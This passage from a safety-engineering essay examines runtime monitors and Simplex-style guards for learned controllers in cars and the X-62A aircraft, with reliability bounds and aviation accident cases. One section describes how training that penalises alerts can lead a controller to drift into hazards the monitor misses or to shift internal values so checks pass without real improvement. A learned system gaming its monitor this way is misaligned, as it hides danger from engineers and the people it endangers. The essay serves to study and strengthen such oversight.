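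Dario and colleagues did not retrain the network, so their figures do not test premise 3, but the designs suggest how much work an update would cause. The approach limits would stay the same. The monitor for unusual images gets its thresholds from the training pictures, so engineers would have to recalculate those thresholds if the training data changed. They would have to replace the boxes after any retraining. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes another monitor of this type. It discards a prediction when the network's internal values lack the meaningful features that its final stage relies on, and engineers would have to identify those features again in a retrained network. In all three cases, coverage could change even after engineers had updated the monitor, because the network would make different mistakes.

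### Training on the monitor's alerts

A monitor's alerts point to situations that the component handles badly, so they are an obvious source of training data. Ferreira and colleagues describe how companies store and label large amounts of data from systems in operation, then use it for retraining. They expect that retraining on data flagged by a monitor will make the system safer in the long run. Their survey reports no experiment that measured coverage before and after such retraining, and there are reasons to expect coverage to fall.

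The monitor raises alerts only for the hazards it catches, so the ones it misses do not enter the training data by this route. In the earlier invented example, version 1 of the controller had 100 hazards per million hours, and the monitor caught 87.5 of them. If retraining removes exactly those 87.5 and changes nothing else, the hazard rate falls to 12.5 and the monitor's coverage falls to zero. The car still has 12.5 accidents per million hours, but an engineer who reused the old coverage would predict about 1.6.

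Real training would not divide the hazards so neatly. A controller that learned from an alert about a parked van might also get better at handling vans that the monitor had failed to detect, which would make the car safer. The training might also introduce new failures, which could make the car more dangerous.

The risk is greater if the maker penalises the controller for every alert during training. The controller can avoid the penalty by driving more safely or by getting into dangers that the monitor cannot detect, such as passing obstacles just outside the lidar's field of view. If the monitor checks internal values, training could move those values inside the accepted boxes without making the answers more accurate. There would be fewer alerts in each case, so the maker could no longer treat a drop in alerts as evidence of safety.

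To measure the effect, a team would have to keep the monitor fixed, retrain the controller on the monitor's alerts, and count all accidents before and after, including those without an alert. Meanwhile, makers can reduce the one-sidedness of the training data by adding randomly chosen trips and near misses recorded by other sensors.

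## Monitors proved safe for any controller

Engineers can sometimes prove, under stated assumptions, that a monitor prevents every hazard of a certain kind whatever the controller does. Such a proof is a controller-independent guarantee. If the assumptions hold, the monitor's coverage of that kind of hazard is 100%, and retraining the controller cannot lower it.

In Popov and Strigini's formula, C(x) is the chance that the monitor catches a failure on demand x. C(x) equals 1 for every demand the proof covers. A constant has zero covariance with any variable, so the correction term drops out, and the accident rate from hazards of this kind is h × (1 − 1) = 0 for any h. Premises 2 and 3 hold within the limits of the proof.

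### How Simplex hands over control

The best-known design with such a guarantee is Simplex, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) presented it in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* as a way to install new control software on a running system, and demonstrated it on a semiconductor manufacturing process. They wanted to replace a controller without putting the plant at risk each time, which is close to the problem that retraining poses. Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex as combining two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other.

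A Simplex system has three parts:

- An untrusted controller does the main task. It can be a neural network or anything else.
- A backup controller keeps the system safe but does the task badly or not at all. In a car it might only brake to a stop. It is simple enough to verify.
- A switching rule decides at regular intervals which of the two controls the machine.

Unlike a wrong calculation, which a checker can discard before anyone uses it, a car's swerve cannot be undone, so the monitor must hand control to the backup while the backup can still keep the system safe. Checking only that the system is safe at this moment is not enough. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, give the example of an aircraft that is still at the minimum distance from its leader, and so has not yet broken any limit, but is closing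 too fast for any controller to prevent a collision.

A state of the machine (its position, speed and so on) is recoverable if the backup could take over in that state and keep the machine safe from then on. At each check, the switching rule computes whether the machine would stay safe until the next check, and still be recoverable then, if the untrusted controller's command went through. If so, the command passes. Otherwise the backup takes over.

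Suppose the machine starts in a recoverable state. If a command passes, the rule has already established that the next state will be recoverable. If the backup takes over, every state it passes through is recoverable too, because the backup could simply carry on from there. So the machine is recoverable at every check, and it never becomes unsafe. With R for the set of recoverable states, the result is:

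For every controller K, a system that starts in R stays in R.

The proof does not depend on how K chooses its commands, so it already covers a retrained network. As with certified control, engineers do not need the hazard rate to show that the car is safe from these hazards, although a bad controller could make the car stop constantly.

### A stopping-distance monitor

Take the example car again, driving at speed v towards a parked van. The backup brakes with deceleration a. It takes effect after a reaction time t, which includes the interval between checks, the calculation and the time the brakes need to respond. The car covers a distance vt before it starts to slow down. Braking then takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, which adds v²/(2a). The monitor must therefore intervene while the van is still at least this far away:

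d = vt + v²/(2a).

A speed of 50 km/h is 13.9 metres per second. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 6 m/s², the car covers 6.9 metres before braking and 16.1 metres while braking, or 23 metres in all. At 100 km/h the total is 78 metres, more than three times as long, because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

But 23 metres is too short for a guarantee that covers every controller. The formula assumes that the car holds its speed during the reaction time, but the untrusted controller is still in charge then and might accelerate. If the car can gain 3 m/s each second, it could be doing 15.4 m/s when the brakes take effect, and its total stopping distance would be about 27 metres. If an engineer chose 23 metres because the current controller never accelerates towards a van, the proof might not hold for the next controller.

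The controller might also steer during that half second. A monitor that checks only the lane ahead cannot guarantee that the car will avoid a lorry in the next lane, so engineers must either make the monitor check everywhere the car could reach before it stops or limit the safety claim to obstacles straight ahead.

### Contracts between the parts

Engineers can write such a guarantee as an assume–guarantee contract, in which a part guarantees a result if its assumptions hold. For the example car, the monitor's contract might guarantee that the car, travelling at 50 km/h, will not hit an obstacle if the monitor detects every obstacle ahead by the time it is 27 metres away, the brakes deliver 6 m/s² within half a second, and the obstacle does not move towards the car. Contracts for other parts supply these assumptions. The brakes, for instance, guarantee their deceleration if the road is dry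 and the tyres are sound.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) says that engineers who update a learned component need not verify the whole system again if the new component satisfies the same contracts and preserves the meaning of the information passed between components. It still lists modular reassessment after an update as an open research problem. How much work modular reassessment saves depends on what the contracts require of the learned component. The braking monitor's contract requires nothing of the controller, so engineers have nothing to check after retraining the controller.

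Other contracts do place requirements on the controller. *Compositional code-level safety verification for automated driving controllers* (Nenchev, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) studies cruise control and lane keeping. A lane-keeping system cannot guarantee on its own that the car will stay in its lane on a bend at every speed, so its guarantee depends on assumptions about the cruise control, whose guarantee in turn depends on assumptions about the steering. The researchers calculated a set of safe states for each system and proved that particular controllers, including neural networks, keep the car within that set. Each proof took minutes on an ordinary workstation. A retrained network would need a new proof, which is quick for these two narrow tasks but may be infeasible for a network that drives from camera images.

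### Five assumptions

A controller-independent guarantee holds only if its assumptions are true. Terrosi and colleagues' lidar monitor also calculated a safe braking distance but missed about a quarter of C2's crashes. Five assumptions matter most for a driving monitor.

In *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), the monitor perceives obstacles itself, using a lidar detector that contains no machine learning. The detector is mathematically guaranteed to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if y ≥ kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. If k is 0.02 and b is 10 centimetres, for example, the monitor will detect an obstacle 50 centimetres high from 20 metres away. The car must be able to stop within those 20 metres even if the controller accelerates, so it must stay below about 41 km/h. For an obstacle 30 centimetres high, the limit falls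 to 25 km/h. The monitor has to enforce the speed limit itself, since an untrusted controller may ignore it. The guarantee also assumes that the lidar works.

**The physical model is right.** On a wet road, the brakes might slow the car by only 4 m/s². A monitor that brakes 27 metres from the van would let the car hit the van at about 20 km/h, even if the controller had not accelerated. Engineers can assume the worst road the car may meet, but the monitor will then brake unnecessarily early on better roads. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how a machine responds, so that a backup designed for the intact machine no longer works.

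**The monitor must be able to act in time.** It needs the authority to override the controller, and it must stay switched on. The emergency brake of the self-driving test car in the 2018 Arizona accident had been switched off beforehand. The monitor also needs enough computing time. If it runs on the same processor as the controller, a larger retrained network could slow it down, and the update would then break the guarantee even if all the controller's commands were normal. Hobbs and colleagues therefore describe a monitor that is completely independent of the main controller.

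**Other road users behave within limits.** *Synergistic Simplex* assumes that all obstacles are stationary. Its guarantee also holds for vehicles moving away, which makes it usable on motorways with separate carriageways, but crossing traffic remains an open problem. The example car takes about 2.8 seconds to stop from 50 km/h, and a pedestrian can walk about 4 metres in that time. To guarantee that the car never hits a pedestrian, a monitor would have to brake whenever somebody stood within 4 metres of the car's path, which in a city is nearly always. Engineers who want a usable car have to assume that most people on the pavement will stay there. Stopping safely also depends on the drivers behind keeping their distance.

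**The system stays in its operational design domain.** Hobbs and colleagues analysed a planned flight test of a learned pilot and specified the domain in detail, with tighter conditions than most roads allow. The test would take place in daylight and good weather, between altitude limits that rule out hitting the ground, and with no other traffic nearby except an aircraft taking photographs. If another aircraft came close, a human safety pilot would take over.

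### What is left when an assumption fails

When an assumption fails, the monitor may still prevent the accident, but the proof no longer guarantees it. The monitor's protection must then be expressed as a coverage figure, which again depends on the controller. Suppose the braking monitor stops the car for every obstacle in clear air but for none in thick fog. The old controller causes 100 hazards per million hours, two of them in fog, while the retrained one causes 30, six of them in fog. Coverage falls from 98% to 80%, and accidents rise from two to six per million hours.

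Engineers can still get a limit that applies to every controller by counting the situations in which the assumption fails. If the car meets 40 obstacles in thick fog per million hours, no controller can cause more than 40 accidents of this kind. The limit is loose, but retraining leaves it alone as long as the controller does not affect how often the assumption fails. Some controllers do. One that follows lorries closely will often have its lidar blocked, and one that drives fast in the rain will run out of braking distance more often. (Engineers can also put a limit on the probability that the monitor itself contains a fault.)

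A system can check while it runs whether the assumptions behind its safety proof still hold. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, give each assumption its own monitor, which estimates the probability that the assumption currently holds, and then combine the estimates. One method is to multiply them, so five assumptions that each hold with 99% probability give about 95% confidence in the safety guarantee. In two case studies, a toy car that has to climb a hill and an underwater vehicle, the combined estimate predicted safety violations better than the individual ones. When confidence drops, the system can slow down or ask for help. But the estimates are statistical and have errors of their own. The proof also covers only one particular neural network, so it would have to be redone after retraining.

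### Letting the monitor use the learned component

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues started from their earlier design, Perception Simplex, in which the lidar detector stops the car if the learned driving system has missed an obstacle. That monitor can only stop the car, and because it has no lane information, it may brake hard for a car parked safely in the next lane.

Synergistic Simplex lets information flow both ways between the learned driver and the monitor. When the driver proposes a dangerous action, the monitor sends back the violated constraint, such as the position of an obstacle, and the driver generates a new proposal. If the new proposal passes the check, the car follows it; otherwise the backup brakes. The safety guarantee still holds for any controller because the monitor checks every proposal in the same way. The proof requires that the check never approves an unsafe action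 and that a safe backup action is always available.

The flow in the other direction is more delicate, because the monitor now uses the output of a learned component. The researchers sort such outputs by how they relate to the learned obstacle detector that the monitor is there to check:

- The monitor may use an independent output, which neither feeds the obstacle detector nor depends on it. Lane detection is their example.
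- It may not use an upstream output, which feeds the obstacle detector, because a single fault could then make both the detector and the monitor miss an obstacle.
- They also exclude downstream outputs, which depend on the obstacle detector. Using them would create a loop that the proof does not handle.

When the monitor has lane information, it brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, only releases the accelerator for those in neighbouring lanes, and ignores all others.

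The researchers tested this in CARLA with TransFuser++, an end-to-end driving network, on roads without traffic and in clear weather. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded the network's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. Artificial failures like these would prove little about how a monitor with ordinary partial coverage handles real ones, but they are a fairer test of a guarantee that is supposed to hold for any command. The researchers ran each of the three systems ten times in each of two situations, 60 runs in all.

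| System | Obstacle in own lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle in next lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex, with lane information | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Neither monitored car completed the route when the obstacle was in its own lane, because each run ended once the car had stopped. The researchers tested the request for a new proposal separately, in the nuPlan simulator, with a planner that could account for the constraints. With this planner, the car completed 29 of 39 runs.

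The monitor's use of lane information limits how freely engineers can retrain the network. The proof shows that a missed obstacle cannot cause an accident as long as lane detection is correct. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues argue that this condition does not reduce safety, since a car that misjudges its lane is already in danger, and Perception Simplex does not protect against that either. They acknowledge that if the network gets both the lane and the obstacle wrong, the risk is higher than with Perception Simplex, though no higher than with the learned driver alone. A retrained network that placed a real obstacle in the wrong lane could prevent the monitor from braking. The guarantee therefore covers every controller that detects lanes correctly, and engineers would have to check lane detection again after each update.

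The rule about independent outputs also covers only whether one part feeds another. Two outputs of one end-to-end network can fail together if they rely on the same internal features, even when neither feeds the other.

### Learned pilots behind fixed limits

The US Air Force has used a similar arrangement to change learned controllers quickly in its Test Pilot School's X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16. According to The Air Current, the aircraft's system of "safety trips" dates from the late 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands over to a human safety pilot. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the experiments stay within a smaller range of flight conditions than the F-16 can handle, which leaves the pilot room to recover.

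The school upgraded the aircraft's computers in 2022 to run machine-learning models but left the safety trips as they were. In December 2022, learned pilots flew 12 tests. Edwards AFB's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* reports that engineers could switch between learned pilots in minutes, and that an official credited the safety trips with letting the team update one with flight data and fly it again within hours without airworthiness or safety problems. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, counts over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights. Some of the flights were mock dogfights in which the X-62A and a crewed F-16 came within 2,000 feet of each other. The safety pilots never had to switch off the learned pilot during the dogfights. Bill Gray, the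 school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that every test counted as "low risk", meaning no riskier than an ordinary F-16 flight.

This is good evidence that fixed limits allow rapid retraining, but the backup includes a human test pilot, which a passenger car does not have. The official accounts also omit how often the trips disconnected the learned pilots.

A later experiment on the same aircraft came closer to a mathematical guarantee. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, replaced the abrupt handover with a gradual one:

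command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command.

The weight λ is close to 0 when the aircraft is far from the edge of the recoverable states and reaches 1 at the edge. The backup was a 180-degree turn at constant altitude. The researchers proved that the aircraft stays recoverable for any pilot, human or learned, as long as a small change in the aircraft's state does not make the pilot's command jump. Typical neural networks meet this mild condition, but a controller that chooses between a few fixed manoeuvres might not.

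In September 2024, over five flights and 14 test points, a human pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. A claim about every possible controller needs this kind of test because a well-behaved network might never approach the limits. The aircraft stayed within its permitted airspace and between its altitude limits of 18,700 and 22,700 feet. It exceeded its 4 g acceleration limit by fractions of a g when the pilot pulled hard. The system had kept the commanded acceleration within the limit, but the aircraft overshot the command because its controls respond in a more complicated way than the researchers' simple model assumed. A larger margin or a better model would fix this. Because the model was wrong, whether the aircraft broke the limit depended on who was flying, and a gentle pilot would not have exposed the error.

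*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a related safety filter that protected a simulated X-62A flown by a neural network. Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that in April 2026 the school tested enhanced rules on the real aircraft that keep autonomous vehicles within limits set by the user, and integrated a third party's autonomous agent into the aircraft.

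### Which hazards a guarantee can cover

In the successful cases, a few direct measurements are enough to recognise the danger, well-understood physics governs what happens next, and there is a safe action that works in time.

| Hazard | What the monitor must know | Safe action | Guarantee for any controller? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft leaves its permitted airspace | Its own position, speed and heading | Turn back | Yes, with margins for wind and model errors |
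| Car hits a stationary obstacle ahead | Distance to the obstacle, its own speed | Brake | Yes, below a speed set by the sensor and the road |
| Car hits a pedestrian who steps out | Where the pedestrian will go | Brake, if there is time | Only if pedestrians move within assumed limits |
| Car drives through a red light | The colour of the right signal | Stop at the line | Only if the monitor can read the signal reliably, which usually takes machine learning |

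A car in a city faces hazards from every row but the first, so a guarantee will usually cover only some of them. In the earlier example, type-A hazards are straight ahead and type-B hazards come from the side. If engineers could prove that the monitor prevents every type-A hazard, they could leave type A out of every later assessment. Version 1 of the controller would then have 8 accidents per million hours, all of type B. Version 2 would have 16, despite its far lower hazard rate. An assessment would reveal this increase only if it included version 2's own type-B failures.

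## Monitors that may be free of faults

A proof that a monitor works for any controller can contain a mistake, and so can the program that implements the monitor. An assessor who is almost sure that both are correct can express the remaining doubt as a probability. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows how to combine this probability with the main component's failure rate to get an upper limit on the accident rate. Engineers can update this limit after retraining the main component, without knowing the monitor's coverage.

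Littlewood and Rushby call a monitor perfect if it will never miss a dangerous failure, even if it departs from its written requirements in harmless ways. The probability of imperfection, p, is the probability that the monitor contains at least one fault that could make it miss a dangerous failure. Since any one monitor is either perfect or not, Littlewood and Rushby interpret p as the share of imperfect monitors among all those the same development process might have produced.

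### Multiplying a failure rate by a doubt

Popov and Strigini showed that engineers cannot safely multiply a component's failure rate by a monitor's miss rate, because both vary from demand to demand. Whether the monitor's program contains a fault is the same for every demand, so there is no covariance to correct for.

Let f be the component's failure rate, which for the example car is its hazard rate. Then

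accident rate = rate at which the component fails and the monitor misses it

≤ rate at which the component fails and the monitor is imperfect

= f × p.

The second line follows from the first because only an imperfect monitor can miss a failure. It is deliberately pessimistic, since it treats an imperfect monitor as if it missed every failure. As a result, the calculation does not depend on coverage, that is, on which of the component's failures the monitor's fault affects. The third line holds because, once f is known, learning that the monitor has a fault does not change the probability that the component will fail in the next hour.

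The two parts may also share sensors, a power supply or a processor, and a fault there could disable both at once. Littlewood and Rushby add a term M for the rate of accidents from such shared mechanisms:

accident rate ≤ M + f × p.

Suppose the controller fails once in 10,000 hours (f = 10⁻⁴ per hour), the monitor has one chance in a thousand of being imperfect (p = 10⁻³), and M is 10⁻⁸ per hour. The limit is 10⁻⁸ + 10⁻⁷ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or about one accident in nine million hours. Testers would need to drive the whole car for about 27 million hours without an accident to show this. They would need 30,000 hours without a hazard to show the value of f alone.

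After retraining, engineers need a new value of f and must re-examine M, but they can keep p because the monitor has not changed. The table shows two possible updates, both of which halve the failure rate. In the second, the maker also gives the controller the monitor's lidar readings, so a lidar fault can now cause errors in both.

| Version | f per hour | p | M per hour | Limit on accident rate per hour |
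|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original controller | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Retrained | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Retrained, now also using the lidar | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ |

*Invented figures.*

Engineers can keep p after replacing the controller only if they judged the monitor against everything a controller might do. Suppose the monitor miscalculates the braking distance above 130 km/h. This fault could not have caused an accident with the old controller, which never drove that fast, but it could with a faster one. Millions of kilometres with the old controller would not have exposed the fault, but trying to prove the monitor correct at every speed would have.

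### Two shutdown systems at Sizewell B

One of the two researchers was involved in assessing Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, in the early 1990s, and the idea grew out of that assessment. Two systems monitor the reactor, and either can shut it down. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of software, partly because it tests its own hardware, so nobody could plausibly claim it was free of faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and far simpler. The software was a public concern at the time. Hansard's *Sizewell B* records a minister telling Parliament in 1991 that the nuclear inspectorate would not let it run until the operator had made an acceptable safety case.

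According to Littlewood's *The use of proof in diversity arguments* (2000), the whole protection system could fail on no more than one demand in ten million (10⁻⁷). The claimed figures in the safety case were 10⁻³ for the primary system and 10⁻⁴ for the secondary. Multiplying them to get 10⁻⁷ is valid only if the two systems fail independently, which nobody could assume. The assessors seem to have reasoned that 10⁻⁴ was so cautious for such a simple system that it made up for any dependence. Littlewood objected that caution about one system is different from dependence between the two, and that an assessor can trade one for the other only by knowing how large the dependence is.

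He proposed instead claiming a probability of 10⁻⁴ that the secondary system was imperfect. The arithmetic is the same, but the multiplication is much easier to defend. In 2000 he still had to assume that failure of the primary was independent of imperfection in the secondary, and argued only that this was more plausible than independence between failures of the two systems. The 2012 paper proved this independence for known values of the two probabilities, and extended the result from a pair of shutdown systems to a component that runs continuously beside a monitor.

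### Putting a value on p

Testers cannot measure p directly, so an assessor has to judge it from evidence such as the monitor's small size, a formal specification, a machine-checked proof and failure-free tests. Littlewood and Rushby consider values from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ credible for suitable software, but admit that nobody had experience of assessing such probabilities. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* lists what might still be wrong after a proof: an unsound proof tool, or a specification that is inconsistent, incomplete or mistaken in some detail.

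A claim that a system is perfect can be more credible than a claim that it has a tiny failure rate because, as Littlewood points out, the two rest on different kinds of evidence. An assessor may believe that a system never fails because it is simple and logical argument supports the claim. Someone who claims one failure in a billion hours concedes that the system has faults, and then needs an impossible amount of testing to show that they rarely cause failures.

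The claim also fails if assurance testing reveals a single dangerous miss, because the monitor is then certainly imperfect and p becomes 1. In the worked example, this would raise the limit from 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ to about 10⁻⁴ per hour, roughly 900 times higher, even if the monitor caught everything else. After such a miss, Littlewood and Rushby would replace the whole monitor rather than repair it.

### Monitors known to miss hazards

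Many useful monitors start with p = 1, including Terrosi and colleagues' lidar monitor, which missed about a quarter of controller C2's crashes. The formula then reduces to M + f, as if the car had no monitor. Leaving M aside, the limit at the default traffic level is 0.50 accidents per kilometre for C2 and 0.29 for C5. Both limits are correct, because the true rates were lower, at 0.120 and 0.125. But the update from C2 to C5 reduced the limit by 42% without making the car safer.

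Engineers can rescue part of the argument by claiming perfection for a narrower task, such as preventing collisions with stationary obstacles straight ahead. They then have to count all other hazards in full:

accident rate ≤ M + f₁ × p + f₂,

where f₁ is the rate of hazards the claim covers and f₂ the rate of those it does not. If a tenth of the controller's failures in the worked example fall outside the claim, f₂ is 10⁻⁵ per hour and the limit is about 1.01 × 10⁻⁵, some 90 times higher than before. Almost all of it comes from f₂, so a better proof of the monitor would hardly help. Engineers would need about 300,000 hours without an uncovered hazard to support that value of f₂, and would have to repeat the test after retraining.

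### Monitoring the wrong thing

A monitor that perfectly detects the condition its designers specified can still do harm if that condition is a poor sign of danger. On 12 May 1997, American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, stalled near West Palm Beach, rolled steeply from side to side and fell more than 3,000 feet. The cockpit display computers contained a monitor for unreliable data. If readings changed implausibly fast, such as a roll angle changing by more than 40 degrees a second, the computers reset themselves and ran a self-test. *Safety Recommendation* (1998), from the NTSB, the American accident investigator, explains that the aircraft really was rolling that fast. The monitor therefore blanked accurate displays for two to three seconds while the pilots were trying to recover.

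The NTSB's report on the 1997 accident, in which one passenger was seriously hurt, attributes the stall to the crew rather than the displays. The crew let the airspeed fall too low and then used poor recovery techniques. The investigators still wanted Airbus to change the software so that such a reset could not happen during an upset.

Littlewood and Rushby stress that the monitor worked exactly as specified. A fast-changing reading usually indicates bad data, but in a stall it may not. How well a condition indicates danger varies with the situation, so an assessor has to treat it as a matter of reliability and cannot include it in a probability of perfection. The same applies to a lidar monitor that measures every distance correctly but brakes for snowflakes.

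A fuel emergency on an Airbus A340 in February 2005 shows what can happen when a monitor's warning depends on the system it monitors. Two computers controlled the flow of fuel between the tanks, and the one in better working order was supposed to be in charge. On a flight from Hong Kong to London, the computer in charge became unable to operate the pumps and valves or send warnings, but it did not hand over control to the other. About eight hours later, one engine ran out of fuel and a second began to lose power, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The crew landed in Amsterdam on three engines.

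The aircraft had a separate device that could detect a low fuel level. According to the AAIB's *Aircraft Accident Report 4/2007* (2007), the warning computer used this device's signal only if both fuel computers had failed, and it registered at least one as working. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers added this rule to prevent false alarms, because the fuel computers had more sensor data and could measure the level more accurately. This rule is part of M in the formula. However small p had been for the low-fuel device, the device could not have helped when a fault in the fuel computers also blocked its warning.

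The investigators recommended that the device always be able to trigger a warning. The *Follow-up Action on Occurrence Report* from the CAA, the British aviation regulator, also records a recommendation that American regulators check other large aircraft for the same dependence. Littlewood and Rushby would also have monitored how the fuel was distributed among the tanks. According to the investigators' timeline, the centre tank stopped emptying nearly eight hours before the first engine failed, so an independent check of the distribution could have warned the crew much earlier than any low-fuel alarm.

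### A separate limit for false alarms

The limit M + f × p leaves out accidents that the monitor causes by intervening needlessly. Littlewood and Rushby give false alarms a limit of their own:

false-alarm rate ≤ M₂ + g × q.

Here q is the probability that the monitor contains a fault that could cause a false alarm, g is how often the monitor would raise false alarms if it had such a fault, and M₂ covers false alarms from shared mechanisms. The component's failure rate does not appear because only the monitor can raise an alarm.

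This limit is harder to keep low. In the accident formula, a modest p of 10⁻³ multiplies an f that is already small, but for false alarms both factors must come from the monitor. Littlewood and Rushby therefore want a much stronger claim, such as q = 10⁻⁶, unless a false alarm does little harm or testing can show that g is small. With g = 10⁻³ per hour and q = 10⁻³, the monitor would raise at most one false alarm in a million hours, apart from those covered by M₂. If one in a hundred needless emergency stops led to a rear-end collision, this would add 10⁻⁸ accidents per hour, about a tenth of the main limit.

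The appropriate value of q depends on the response to an alarm. On the A340, a false fuel warning would have sent the pilots through a checklist, so a modest claim would have been enough. On Flight 903, a false alarm blanked the displays when the pilots most needed them, so a stronger claim was needed.

Retraining the controller can affect this limit even though f is not in it, because testers measure g with a particular controller driving. A new controller that passes closer to parked cars may trigger a faulty monitor more often. The formula also doesn't help with a monitor already known to brake needlessly, as the simulated lidar monitor did. For that monitor q is 1, and engineers have to measure the false-alarm rate with each new controller.

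### When beliefs about f and p are linked

The derivation assumes that f and p are known numbers. In practice an assessor is unsure of both, and evidence about one may change their estimate of the other. For example, if the component fails a test because its developers misunderstood a requirement, the monitor's developers may have misunderstood it too. The average of f × p is then higher than the product of the two averages.

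For two shutdown systems, Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a probability C that a common mistake defeats both. They suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, in line with the lowest figure British nuclear assessors recommend claiming for common causes. With 10⁻³ for the first system's failure probability and 10⁻² for the second's imperfection, the limit is 2 × 10⁻⁵ per demand, half of which comes from C. They think a monitored system can do without C. The main component follows detailed operating requirements, while the monitor checks a simple property taken directly from the safety case, so they find it very plausible that an assessor's beliefs about the two are independent.

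That is less plausible for a learned component that trained with the monitor switched on. If the monitor has a blind spot, training that penalises alerts could have pushed the controller towards behaviour the monitor misses, so if the monitor is imperfect, the controller is probably worse as well. Suppose p = 10⁻³ and the assessor expects f to be 10⁻⁴ per hour if the monitor is perfect but 10⁻³ if it is not. The correct limit, without M, is 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶ per hour, ten times the result of multiplying p by the usual f.

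Testing the controller with the monitor switched off removes most of this problem. A controller with a failure rate of 10⁻³ would have practically no chance of driving 30,000 hours without a hazard, so a clean test rules out the bad case whether or not the monitor has a blind spot. The test would also expose a controller that had learned to leave the braking to the monitor. But if the testers and the monitor's designers used the same simulator, and it omits something important, such as spray from lorries, both estimates may be too optimistic.

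Littlewood and Rushby also report a method that needs no assumption about how the beliefs are linked, which they summarise as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% confident that f is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that p is below 10⁻³ can be at least 85% confident that f × p is below 10⁻⁷. The method gives the assessor a level of confidence rather than an expected accident rate.

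### Almost perfect monitors

Long testing without a failure is weak evidence that a monitor is perfect, because a monitor that fails once in a billion demands would very likely pass the same tests. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) point out in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* that if an assessor can state only limited beliefs before testing, in the worst case even endless successful tests add no confidence in perfection.

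They therefore accept a system as "quasi-perfect" if its probability of failure per demand is at most some tiny number ε. A reactor might need its protection system twice a year for 50 years, or 100 times in all. With ε = 10⁻⁴, there is about a 99% chance that a quasi-perfect system never fails in that time. If p is now the probability that the second system is not even quasi-perfect, and f the first system's failure probability per demand, then

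probability that both fail ≤ ε × (1 − p) + f × p.

Setting ε to zero gives the original result. Failure-free testing now lowers the upper limit on p. In one illustration, the assessor begins with at least 90% belief in perfection, f is at most 10⁻⁴ and ε is 10⁻⁶. After a thousand demands without a failure, the limit falls from about 0.10 to 0.047, and after 100,000 it falls to 0.025. It reaches 10⁻⁶ per demand only after ten million, when ε accounts for nearly all of it.

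This extension suits a reactor better than a car, because a car may meet a hundred demands an hour. At that rate, with ε = 10⁻⁶, the first term alone would allow 10⁻⁴ accidents per hour, which is no better than the example controller without a monitor. The first term does not include f because a quasi-perfect system can still fail, and its failures might fall on exactly the demands where the first system fails. An engineer could make the term roughly f × ε by instead defining ε as the chance of missing a hazard that the controller has caused. But that chance is 1 − c, the uncovered fraction, which retraining can change.

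### Monitors that perceive with machine learning

Bloomfield and Rushby reserve very strong claims for systems whose guards use no machine learning to perceive the surroundings or choose an action. They call such systems "assuredly guarded" and say the best of these guards may count as possibly perfect. If a guard uses a neural network for perception, engineers can verify only its rules for judging actions.

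In most cases, the value of p follows directly from its definition. Vardal and colleagues' monitor for speed-sign recognition chose the right accuracy group for 92% of pictures, which is useful, but some of its errors would let the car drive normally when it should slow down, so p is 1. A network with no known errors would be a better candidate, but Bloomfield and Rushby see no way to justify a small p for one. Methods that guarantee a network's answer won't change when its input changes slightly work only for fairly simple networks, and they don't guarantee that the answer is correct, which a monitor requires.

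The fatal 2018 accident in Arizona shows that a perception system can detect a hazard and still mishandle it. The car first detected a woman pushing a bicycle 5.6 seconds before hitting her. Its radar and lidar then classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and because the label kept changing, the car never correctly predicted her path. Bloomfield and Rushby note that developers now use better ways of combining sensors, but that nobody knows how to provide assurance for them. Adding a second, differently built perception system supports only a weak claim, because some scenes are hard for both.

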